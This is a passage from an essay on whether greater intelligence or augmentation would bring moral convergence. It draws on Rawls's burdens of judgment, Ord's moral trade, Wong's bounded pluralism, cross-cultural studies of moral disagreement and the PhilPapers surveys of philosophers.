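2. People agree about which considerations matter but give them different weights. Intelligence would mostly leave this in place. It might correct a weight that depends on one shocking news story, but two careful people can both care about privacy and safety and still weigh them differently.
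3. Concepts are vague and have hard cases. Intelligence would reduce this, since augmented people could replace a word such as "person" with several more exact terms and stop arguing about the word. They would still have to decide which of the beings it used to cover have a right to life.
4. People's experience of life shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values. Intelligence would leave this, because a brilliant nurse and a brilliant soldier have still lived different lives. A device that gave each of them the other's memories might reduce it, but it would do so by changing their experience.
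5. Different kinds of moral consideration support each side, and it is hard to reach an overall judgment. Intelligence would reduce the part of the difficulty that comes from having to keep many things in mind at once. If there is no correct way to add up a promise to one friend and a benefit to a hundred strangers, a better memory will not supply one.
6. Social institutions have room for only some values, so a society has to choose among them. Intelligence would leave this, though cleverer institutions might accommodate a few more. No country can have an established church and also give every religion the same official status.

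On this assessment, greater intelligence would not fully remove any of the six sources of disagreement. It would help most with the quality of evidence and least with differences in how people weigh considerations, differences in their experience, and the limits of institutions. Rawls thought that free people would continue to hold different religious and philosophical doctrines, and that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society committed to one of them. If he was right, a consensus on such doctrines among free augmented people would be surprising.

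Optimists can answer that a burden on judgment may only delay agreement. Rawls said that the first four sources are not peculiar to morality and apply mainly to theoretical reasoning. Scientists also face conflicting evidence, weigh considerations differently, use vague concepts and have different backgrounds, yet they agree about a great deal. But scientists can settle many of their disputes by experiment, and it is hard to see how people could use an experiment to determine how much privacy is worth.

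Rawls hoped that citizens who disagreed about religion and the good life would still support shared principles of justice, but critics have also noticed that the burdens of judgment seem to affect views about justice just as much. If people can agree about justice despite these burdens, they might agree about other values too; otherwise, disagreement among reasonable people goes further than Rawls allowed. His list of burdens makes complete agreement look unlikely, but we can't tell from it how much disagreement to expect.

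### Two walkers

Rawls was explaining why people already disagree. Forethought argues that present agreement is a poor guide to what people would think after much more reflection. It is arguing against a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power arrive at the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it.

Part of the argument is that some goods serve many different ends, as health does for both hedonists and preference-satisfaction theorists. Forethought imagines two groups that each list the improvements they would make to the world, in order of priority. Both might start by curing the easily curable diseases and then end extreme poverty. They could work together for a very long time before their lists diverged. At that point they might face a choice between two futures, each nearly ideal for one group and closed to the other, and their earlier cooperation would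 not have revealed this conflict.

Social pressure also makes present agreement look deeper than it is. Forethought notes that people who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade with others, so they have practical reasons to conform. Outward conformity can turn into belief, as it did among the Mormons. Augmented people who depended less on their neighbours' approval might feel freer to disagree.

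The other part of the argument is that moral views may be close together only because, as Forethought suggests, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whatever directions they chose. If their paths differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

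One argument treats reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which chance influences each step. The typical distance between two independent random walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, which is slower than if they walked in different straight lines, but it keeps growing. Technology would also widen the range of directions people could take. Some might remain biological while others uploaded their minds to computers and rewrote them, and they might consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Two friends who chose different augmentations could end up with less in common than strangers have now.

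The comparison assumes that the ground is flat. If it slopes down to a single valley, walkers who set off in different directions can end up in the same place. If two walkers each cover a tenth of their remaining distance to the bottom every day, the gap between them shrinks by 99 per cent in 44 days. The comparison therefore illustrates what happens if nothing draws reflective people together, but it isn't evidence for that assumption. Moral truth could draw them together, and so could a shared human nature.

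### If there is a moral truth

Forethought accepts that its demanding kind of convergence is more likely if moral realism is true. But it expects the true moral view to seem strange to most people, so it thinks realism would make people more likely to share moral beliefs and less likely to act on them.

How serious this is depends on what people now care about when they try to do good. Consider a woman who works to relieve poverty because she cares about the poor. If she learned that another cause was morally more important, she might continue exactly as before. A second woman does the same work because she thinks it is the best thing she can do, so she would switch if she learned otherwise. Philosophers say that only the second woman wants to do good *de dicto*, that is, to do whatever turns out to be best.

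Forethought thinks that few people today behave like the second woman. It gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would see no justification for favouring their partner over anyone else, and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present, and do not regard what that more reflective self would think as a reason to change their plans.

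The example applies less strongly to augmented people, who would have done the reflecting themselves. A person who has worked through an argument is in a different position from one who has only heard that a wiser self would accept it. Many people have given up meat, or given away much of their income, because an argument persuaded them. But many others have accepted the same arguments and changed nothing, though they were intelligent enough to understand them.

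### If there is no moral truth

Forethought's discussion of anti-realism concentrates on subjectivism. People's present preferences plainly differ, and many are about the person who has them. For example, each of us cares especially that we ourselves don't starve. Some subjectivists appeal instead to the preferences people would have after idealised reflection. On that view, agreement depends on whether everyone's reflection would lead to the same preferences.

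Reflection might lead people to agree if there were one correct way to reflect. But a subjectivist who doubts that there are objective moral standards has little reason to believe in an objective standard for reflection. If each person may reflect in the way they now think best, they must decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how much to give simplicity, how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Two people who start with identical values could choose different procedures and end up with different values.

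Forethought gives the example of two classical utilitarians who already agree on far more than most people do. Both think of wellbeing as pleasant experience, and they may also agree that a suitable computer could have experiences. They could still disagree about what exactly pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones that nobody has ever had.

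Suppose that Carla and Dev share a moral theory but disagree about which experience is best. Carla thinks it is a quiet contentment, and Dev thinks it is an intense awe beyond anything humans can now feel. The two experiences take the same amount of energy to produce, and each person assigns, for illustration, 10 units of value to their favourite and 1 unit to the other's. If all the available energy goes to producing awe, Carla will think the result a tenth as good as it could have been, and Dev will think the same if it all goes to contentment. If they divide the energy equally, each will think the result 55 per cent as good.

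Measuring pleasure in the brain could settle Carla and Dev's dispute only if they agreed on what to measure. A hedonist might object that the dispute is factual because, if pleasure is a quantity in the brain, like heat, a good enough instrument could show whether contentment or awe contains more of it. But Dev may count intensity, while Carla counts how completely a feeling satisfies the person who has it. Forethought argues that, if anti-realism is true, experiences have no shared and obvious objective quality that indicates how valuable they are. In that case, even a complete description of both brains would not settle which measure to use.

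Carla and Dev could also try each other's favourite. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Augmentation might let far more people make such comparisons, and they might largely agree. But some experiences may be impossible to have without becoming a very different person. If Carla has to rebuild her mind to feel Dev's awe, the person who reports on it afterwards may no longer have Carla's standards.

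Experience itself might also teach people what is good. Forethought discusses a view on which goodness is a property of experiences, and our direct access to that property inclines us to believe that the experience is good. If this view is right, Carla and Dev would have something to converge on. Forethought sees some merit in it but thinks nobody should be confident of it.

Classical utilitarianism leaves fewer of these choices open than most moral views do. Someone who values knowledge, beauty and friendship as well as pleasure has to decide how to trade them off, and whether a second great library adds as much value as the first. Forethought doubts that shared human preferences can settle such details, and compares relying on them to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. It therefore considers it less plausible than many people do that humans would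 converge with one another but not with aliens and AIs. Anything strong enough to make humans agree on every detail would probably have to come from the world itself, and would then lead other minds to the same views.

This inference depends on Forethought's standard, under which getting a few details wrong can lose most of the value of the future. Shared human preferences may be enough for people to agree that torture is wrong, even if they are too coarse to settle whether contentment or awe is better. Carla and Dev would vote the same way on most questions that parliaments now consider, and they could bargain over their difference if they ever controlled enough energy for it to matter. Whether their remaining disagreement is serious depends on how much of what people care about depends on choices like theirs.

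## Agreement on some questions and compromise on the rest

Carla and Dev agree about nearly everything except which experience is best, and they could bargain over the energy they both want. Some people predict a similar outcome for augmented humanity, in which clear thinkers agree on part of ethics and handle the rest through common rules and deals. Yudkowsky's proposal, which acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, would suit such a world.

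### Which questions would close

People are usually expected to agree that needless suffering is bad and worth preventing when that takes little sacrifice. Nearly everyone already believes some version of this. People often tolerate suffering because ending it would require them to give something up, and technology could reduce that sacrifice. If cheap substitutes replaced meat, for example, hardly anyone would have a motive to defend factory farming, and most people might look back on it with horror. Convenience would explain much of that change, so the change would be weak evidence that better reasoning leads people to agree.

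The same people expect other questions to stay open:

- how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people (population ethics);
- whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else;
- whether nature matters apart from the creatures that experience it;
- whether a nation or a species has claims beyond those of its members;
- whether some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

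Hardly anyone defends suffering for its own sake, so once people can prevent it without giving anything up, they have little reason not to. The questions that remain open involve choices that logic doesn't settle. In population ethics, for example, a theorem shows that several attractive principles cannot all be true, so everyone has to choose one to give up. People also agree less about suffering than they seem to, because they differ on which suffering is needless. Someone who thinks that cheap eggs justify a hen's discomfort does not regard the discomfort as needless.

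Forethought gives another reason to expect some questions to be harder than those people have settled so far. Mistreated groups won much of the progress against discrimination by protesting, striking and arguing their own case. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. Augmented people would have to recognise the claims of such groups without hearing from their members.

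### Limits on adequate moralities

Agreement might stop partway if, as the philosopher David Wong argues in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities. He thinks moralities emerge from human culture because people need to cooperate and each person needs a coherent set of motives. A code that serves these purposes badly is inadequate, however many people accept it.

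In a review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christopher Gowans explains how human nature narrows the range of adequate moralities. People are partly selfish, so a morality that relied on pure altruism would fail. Every adequate morality therefore needs some norm of returning good for good. People also learn through close relationships, especially with those who raise them, to set priorities and carry out plans, so an adequate morality must leave room for special duties to family and others close to us.

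Many codes fit within these limits. Wong compares traditions that give most weight to relationships and community with those that give most weight to individual autonomy and rights. Suppose a woman gets a job offer abroad while her father is ill. People in both traditions can see that her father has a claim on her and that her freedom matters, but they may rank the two differently. If societies can cooperate and their members can flourish under either ranking, Wong has no grounds for calling either the only correct morality. On his view, augmented people would probably all condemn a code without reciprocity, but could still disagree about whether the daughter should go.

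A universalist, who believes in a single true morality, can reply that one principle may require different acts in different circumstances. Wong answers that groups also differ in their basic priorities, and that universal limits do not settle those priorities. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong does not fully explain which group's norms determine whether a moral claim is true when the people making it belong to several groups, such as a Confucian family in the largely individualist United States. If augmented people belonged to many overlapping groups, the remaining disagreements might divide individuals as much as societies.

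Another objection in the review, which matters more for augmentation, is that Mahayana Buddhists believe anyone can completely overcome self-interest through disciplines such as meditation. If they are right, selfishness is not a fixed limit on morality. Augmentation might also weaken selfishness, and people who no longer needed anything in return for doing good could live under moral codes that would fail today. Wong's limits depend on current human nature, so they may not hold for people who have changed it.

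### The same rules for different reasons

Wong thinks every adequate morality should include a willingness to live peacefully with people who hold rival moral views. John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes a society of such people, who disagree about the meaning and purpose of life but support the same principles of justice. In his model case, some citizens support basic liberties because their religion teaches toleration, and others because they accept a broad liberal philosophy, such as Kant's or Mill's. A third group relies on no wider doctrine and thinks that political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

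Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it serves its interests, as two hostile states might keep a treaty. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win. We can tell the two kinds of agreement apart by asking whether each side would still support the rules if it became dominant.

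If augmentation made one group far more intelligent a decade before everyone else, a truce that depended on a balance of power might collapse, whereas an overlapping consensus should survive. But Rawls may have been too pessimistic about truces. In his account, self-interested reasoning cannot lead people to moderate their demands or cooperate. Basu (2021) proposes revising that account in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*.

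An overlapping consensus also must start from shared ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls took his principles from ideas in the public culture of a democracy, above all the freedom and equality of its citizens and the aim of cooperating on fair terms. He did not build them as a compromise among existing worldviews. People whose society lacked those ideas would have less basis for a consensus.

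Rawls doubted whether utilitarians could join the consensus, because restricting the liberties of a few might sometimes produce the most welfare overall. He hoped they could still support liberal principles as a means to welfare. An augmented utilitarian might be a less reliable partner, since someone better at calculating consequences would find more cases in which breaking the rules would increase welfare. But she might also see more clearly how much damage people do by making exceptions for themselves.

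### Moral trade

People who share basic rules still disagree about much else, but they can sometimes make a deal that each considers an improvement. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and gives animals no moral weight. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and he agrees to stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

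Forethought gives a simpler case. Annie cares a lot about recycling but drops litter, and Bob cares a lot about litter but doesn't recycle. Suppose that Annie values Bob's recycling at 10 and would find it a nuisance, worth minus 2, to take her litter home. Bob values a litter-free Annie at 8 and puts the nuisance of recycling at minus 3. These invented numbers give four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to Annie | Value to Bob |
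|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bob changes | 10 | −3 |
| Only Annie changes | −2 | 8 |
| Both change | 8 | 5 |

If they make no deal, neither changes. Only the last outcome is better for both of them than no deal, so it is the one they could freely agree on. The numbers in each column measure value by that person's own standards, so nobody has to decide whether Annie's 8 is worth more than Bob's 5.

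The table also shows why the deal might fail. Once Bob recycles, Annie does better by her own standards if she secretly keeps littering, scoring 10 instead of 8. Ord uses "factual trust" to mean confidence that the other party is keeping the bargain. People can build it by checking on each other, or by depositing money that they lose if they cheat. He thinks it is harder to secure "counterfactual trust", which is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Bob was going to start recycling anyway, Annie gains nothing by changing her habits.

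Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out. Both support Oxfam and would prefer that it get the $2,000, so they send the money there.

More intelligent people should be better at finding such deals. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to help as well, by searching for trades and making unbreakable contracts. This would help most with factual trust. It might do less for counterfactual trust, because a clever negotiator is also good at hiding what she was going to do anyway. Someone who doesn't care about animals might also start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could reduce the benefits, but points out that people would stop offering such deals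 if they thought doing so made things worse overall.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought applies the same idea to the distant future. In its example, most people hold common-sense moral views and think a flourishing society in the Milky Way would be nearly as good as any future could be. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and so care about every galaxy people could reach. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority.

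Suppose people can reach 1,000 galaxies, and the majority has 90 per cent of the power and, for simplicity, cares only about the Milky Way. Suppose also that without a deal, each group would get a share of every galaxy in proportion to its power. The majority would then get 90 per cent of what it wants, and the utilitarians would get 10 per cent. If the utilitarians give up their tenth of the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies, the majority gets 100 per cent and the utilitarians get 999 galaxies, or 99.9 per cent. Both groups come close to their ideal future without agreeing on what makes a future good.

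The utilitarians can make this deal only because they own something the majority wants. A majority that controlled everything from the start would gain nothing by trading with them. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome, and adds that under majority rule the majority could ban things that only a minority values. The majority must also tolerate what the utilitarians build. If it regarded 999 galaxies of blissful digital minds as an abomination, it would object to them even if they were far away.

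### When both sides want everything

The galaxies are easy to divide because a small part of the universe nearly satisfies one group. Dividing energy between Carla and Dev is harder because each can always use more, and each values the other's favourite experience a tenth as much as their own. Any transfer of energy therefore benefits one of them exactly as much as it harms the other, so no trade can improve on the division they start with.

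Forethought thinks this problem is likely whenever two groups value resources without limit and want to use them in different, very specific ways. Sometimes one use can serve both. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But two groups that both consider worship supremely important and worship different gods may find no activity that satisfies both. Each would probably gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other. People can therefore find compromise harder even as they become more alike in what they care about.

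Wealth and reflection could make the problem more common. People usually want a second house less than a first, so those who are rich enough may spend most of their extra resources on goals they never tire of pursuing. Some of these goals are altruistic, but Forethought notes that a person might also want ever more galaxies to own, or ever more shrines to himself. It also thinks that AI-assisted reflection might lead more people to adopt moral views that set no upper limit on value. Augmented people could then have fewer bargains available to them, even if they were better at making them.

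### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. Suppose Annie threatens to dump a lorryload of rubbish on Bob's favourite beach unless he recycles. If he gives in, he ends up at minus 3. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he ends up at minus 20 and she loses 1. Either way, he does worse than the 0 he would have had without her. Forethought gives the example of someone indifferent to animals who threatens to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who cares about them.

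Even rare threats could do great damage if bad outcomes can be much worse than good outcomes are good. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to good uses and 1 per cent goes to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on a threat does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total value is 99 minus 100, and the world is worse than nothing. People with the best values may also lose most of their resources to extortion if they are less willing to make threats, even if nobody carries one out.

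Forethought admits it has not studied threats closely, and says little has been published about them because discussing threats can make them more likely. It is also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Greater intelligence could help people design such a system, but the unbreakable commitments that would let Bob trust Annie's promise would also make her threat more credible.

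### Agreement on terms

Annie and Bob would agree that they should make their deal, but they would disagree as much as before about how much litter matters. Moral trade therefore produces consensus on terms without resolving the disagreement about value. An overlapping consensus is closer to agreement on value, because citizens accept the principles of justice as morally right, not merely useful. But it covers only the basic rules of a society, and people may still reject one another's reasons for accepting them.

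People can come to value what they first did only as part of a trade. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, and suggests that Paul might grow more compassionate towards animals after giving up meat in a trade. His views and his trading partner's would then converge through habit rather than persuasion. Similarly, if Annie came to care about litter as much as Bob does, she would take hers home without getting anything in return, and Bob would have one less reason to recycle.

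## How much moral disagreement comes from mistakes

Annie and Bob need a bargain only if they would still disagree about litter once they were better informed. If Annie drops litter because she thinks street cleaners pick it all up, seeing litter along the nearest river might change her mind and make the bargain unnecessary. The more disputes rest on factual mistakes like hers, the more agreement augmentation should bring.

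Nobody has measured how much moral disagreement comes from mistakes. To do so, researchers would have to find people who disagree, get them to accept the same facts, correct their reasoning and count the disputes that remain. Instead, researchers have looked for disputes in which people already seem to agree on the facts, estimated statistically what better-informed people would think, and studied philosophers, whose training should protect them from simple mistakes.

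### Disputes in which people seem to share the facts

Arguments from moral disagreement are ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks a thing good and another thinks it bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. But the two may disagree because they hold different factual beliefs about the thing. Richard Brandt checked for this in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona.

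Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. Hopi adults did not object, while many white Americans would have called the game cruel. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found none, and concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to harming animals.

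It is hard to be sure that no such belief exists. Michele Moody-Adams objected that an outsider rarely understands a practice well enough to know that both groups are judging the same act. Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, argue more generally that philosophers should use systematic research to settle the empirical claims in their arguments rather than guess, as many have.

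John Doris and Alexandra Plakias applied that advice to moral disagreement in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They asked whether factual error, partiality or bad reasoning could explain particular disputes. Their main example came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that white men in the American South share a culture of honour, in which a man should answer a serious insult, with violence if necessary.

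In one of Nisbett and Cohen's experiments, male students at the University of Michigan walked down a corridor, where an accomplice bumped into some of them and swore at them. The researchers compared saliva samples from before and after. Cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose 79 per cent in insulted southerners but only 33 per cent in insulted northerners. Among students who weren't insulted, it rose 42 per cent in southerners and 39 per cent in northerners. Testosterone rose 12 per cent in insulted southerners, 6 per cent in insulted northerners and 4 per cent in the rest.

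A man's hormonal response to an insult doesn't show whether he thinks violence is right. In an experiment that came closer to measuring values, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers across the country letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In the other he had stolen cars because he needed money. Employers in the South and West answered the killer more sympathetically than northern employers did, but the regions treated the thief alike. Doris and Plakias saw no obvious mistake that would explain the difference, and tentatively took it to be fundamental.

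Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser replied in 2010 that the two regions may still disagree about facts. A southerner might believe, for instance, that a man who ignores an insult invites robbery or worse. This may once have been true. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honour to herders, whose animals were easy to steal and who lived where the law was weak. If southerners would stop excusing violence over insults once they accepted that the police could protect them, the moral disagreement derives from a factual one.

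Doris and Plakias also used a case that specifies the facts. In a then-unpublished study, Kaiping Peng and colleagues described a town where a member of an ethnic minority has committed a murder. Unless the authorities punish someone quickly, rioters will kill and injure many people from that minority. The police chief and the judge can prevent this by convicting a man they know is innocent. Chinese participants were less likely than Americans of European descent to say that convicting him was wrong or that the officials deserved punishment, and more inclined to hold the potential rioters responsible.

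Even here the two groups may have believed different things about the case, because people do not always believe what a story tells them. An American who doubts that the conviction would stop the riot, or expects the lie to come out, is judging a different case from someone who believes the riot would stop and the lie would stay secret. Researchers could ask participants what they expected to happen and compare only those who gave the same answer. If the national difference persisted, it would be much better evidence of a fundamental disagreement.

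Fraser and Hauser thought they had a better candidate for a moral disagreement that doesn't come from a mistake. In many populations, people judge it worse to cause a death by acting than to allow one by doing nothing. People in a rural Mayan community in Mexico did not, although they did distinguish between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. The disagreement seems to be about which features of an act matter, and no fact about the outcome would settle it.

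However, Mayans who were more educated and less rural did judge harmful acts to be worse than omissions. Schooling or a change in how people live may therefore bring the groups into agreement, but not necessarily by correcting a mistake. Many consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would say the villagers were right to treat acts and omissions alike.

These studies identify a few disputes that may be fundamental, but researchers chose those disputes for that reason, so the studies don't show how common such disputes are. *The Argument from Agreement* (Sauer 2019) claims that there is little moral disagreement. It uses this claim to argue against moral realism, on the grounds that we should expect a lot of disagreement if moral facts existed independently of our minds. If Sauer is right about how little people disagree, augmented people would start closer to consensus than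 one would think from reading newspapers, though they might still move apart as they reflected.

### Estimating what informed people would think

Political scientists have a way to estimate how opinion would change if everyone knew more. They take a survey that asks people what they think about policy and also tests their knowledge of politics. They then fit an equation to the answers. With a single social group, it looks like this:

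probability of support = f(a + bK + cG + dKG)

K is a person's score on the knowledge test, and G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The function f turns the sum into a probability. b measures how support varies with knowledge among people outside the group, c measures how the group differs when knowledge is zero, and d measures how much the effect of knowledge differs inside the group. Real models include many characteristics, such as income, race, sex and education. Researchers then give everyone the highest knowledge score, keep their other characteristics the same, and average the predicted probabilities.

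Suppose a survey on legalising euthanasia gives the following invented figures for support. Half the population attends a religious service every week, and half of the attenders and half of the non-attenders are well informed.

| | Poorly informed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly | 30% | 30% |
| Does not attend weekly | 50% | 70% |

At present 45 per cent of the population supports legalisation. If everyone answered like the well-informed members of their own group, support would rise to 50 per cent, but the gap between the groups would grow from 30 points to 40. In this example, more information would leave the country more evenly divided, and religion would predict people's views more reliably.

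Scott Althaus applied this method to American election surveys in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). His simulated informed public was more liberal on social questions such as abortion, more favourable to free markets, and more supportive of an active foreign policy, but less supportive of military force. Opinion typically shifted by several percentage points, which left the public still divided. The informed public moved left on some questions and right on others, so information did not simply convert people to one party's values.

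Bryan Caplan applied a similar method to beliefs about the economy in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He used a 1996 survey of 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists to estimate what the public would believe if everyone had an economist's training but kept their income, job security and ideology. The simulated public was much closer to the economists on subjects such as trade and immigration. Caplan estimated that self-interest and ideology explained no more than a fifth of the original gap between the economists and the public.

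Caplan's result suggests that training can remove much disagreement about how the world works. It provides little evidence about values, because his questions mostly concerned causes and effects and his model held ideology fixed. Two people who come to agree that a tariff raises prices may still disagree about whether protecting a steel town is worth the higher prices.

Althaus and Caplan compared people who already knew more with people who knew less, and assumed that the second group would think like the first if it learned the same things. Neither observed anyone becoming better informed. People who know a lot about politics may also be more curious, have different friends, or have absorbed the opinions of their university, and a model can adjust only for differences that the survey recorded. Some of the apparent effect of knowledge may be an effect of intelligence, but the correlation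 between intelligence and attitudes could also reflect other differences between people.

The knowledge tests also do a poor job of covering the facts that moral disputes depend on. For example, someone can know which party controls Congress without knowing how often doctors misjudge a terminal illness. An experiment that gave relevant evidence to a random half of the participants would be more convincing, but it could cover only a few facts at a time and could not make the participants fully informed.

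### What philosophers think

Moral philosophers are the closest we have to people who have corrected the ordinary mistakes in moral thinking. They know the main arguments, look for inconsistencies as part of their job, and have colleagues who point out the ones they miss. If most moral disagreement came from mistakes, we would expect moral philosophers to agree about ethics more than other people do.

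In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world to take a survey, which they report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). 1,785 completed it, most of them trained in the analytic tradition of English-speaking universities. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, and choose more than one.

They divided almost evenly on moral theory. Thirty-seven per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another 32 per cent favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism. On moral realism, 62 per cent were in favour and 26 per cent against.

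The survey also included two famous cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Sixty-three per cent of respondents would divert it, and 13 per cent would not. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Only 22 per cent would push him, and 56 per cent would not. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided.

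Philosophers agreed more on some practical questions. About 82 per cent thought a first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. They split again on food, with 48 per cent accepting meat-eating and 45 per cent favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet. Argument may explain some of the agreement about abortion and capital punishment, but philosophers also tend to move in the same social circles, and many academics in other departments probably hold the same views.

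In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible. The correlation was −0.65, one of the strongest they found. Whether God exists is not a question about values, so a good part of the disagreement about abortion may be derivative, as Ben's opposition to euthanasia might be. The correlation does not prove this, since moral convictions can also lead people towards or away from religion. If the dispute is derivative, settling it requires settling whether God exists, which philosophers have not done.

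Bourget and Chalmers had asked some of the same questions in 2009. The table compares answers from the two years, both for philosophers in similar departments and for the people who responded both times. Its percentages can't be compared directly with those above, because they cover different groups of philosophers, exclude anyone who chose several answers and count skipped questions as "other".

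| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| Would divert the trolley | 68.2% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 67.4% |
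| Would not divert it | 7.6% | 11.9% | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Between the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, support for moral realism rose slightly, but no moral theory moved towards general acceptance. On the trolley problem, the case with the clearest majority, opinion became more divided. Most individual views barely changed, which Bourget and Chalmers take to confirm the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, but if good arguments regularly ended disputes, opinion would probably have shifted more. PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent, so there is no later one to compare.

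Specialists in normative ethics agree with each other slightly more than other philosophers do about trolley cases, which gives the optimist a little support. Leaving out "other" answers, 88 per cent of these specialists would divert the trolley, compared with 82 per cent of other philosophers, and 76 per cent would refuse to push the man, compared with 71 per cent. Studying ethics may have brought them a little closer together, but people also choose their specialisms, sometimes because of what they already believe. The risk of being misled by this is clearest in the philosophy of religion, where 78 per cent of specialists believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers.

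### The order of the questions

Philosophers also make some of the mistakes their training might be expected to prevent. In a 2012 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read cases. For example, someone who has just refused to push a man off a footbridge may be less willing to divert a trolley, even though the trolley case is the same. They gave such cases to philosophers, including ethicists, and to other academics and non-academics. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some apparently adjusted their principles to fit judgments that the order had produced.

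In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on that issue.

Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in their own survey. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 89 per cent would divert the trolley if they read that case first, but only 78 per cent if they read the footbridge case first. (One summary table reverses these figures, but the text and a more detailed table support the order given here.) For at least a tenth of those philosophers, the answer to the trolley case depended on the order of the questions. The effect seems unusual, however, because Bourget and Chalmers found no reliable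 order effect in any of the nine other pairs of related questions they tested.

Order effects show that error contributes to disagreement even among experts. A person whose memory was good enough to hold all the versions of a case in mind at once might avoid them, but removing the error would not necessarily produce agreement. If philosophers give more considered answers after reading the trolley case first, correcting the other answers would still leave 11 per cent in the minority. If reading the footbridge case first makes people notice something important about killing, correcting the other answers would leave 22 per cent in the minority. Either way, most of the disagreement about pushing the man would remain, because order had much less influence on that question.

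### Why argument does not settle philosophy

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers, co-author of the survey, considers why philosophers agree so little. He accepts that they have made progress by ruling out many specific theories, inventing new ones and understanding the old ones better. But he argues that they have converged less on true answers to the big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have.

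Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems in mathematics. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and a century later philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. They do agree on some moral and political questions that once divided them, such as whether all people are equal, but Chalmers thinks this reflects a change in society at large.

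His immediate explanation is that philosophers have nothing as decisive as a proof or an experiment, because an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion usually needs at least one premise that an opponent can deny without much embarrassment. Consider this argument:

1. It is right to divert the trolley, killing one person to save five.
2. There is no morally important difference between diverting the trolley and pushing the man.
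3. Therefore it is right to push the man.

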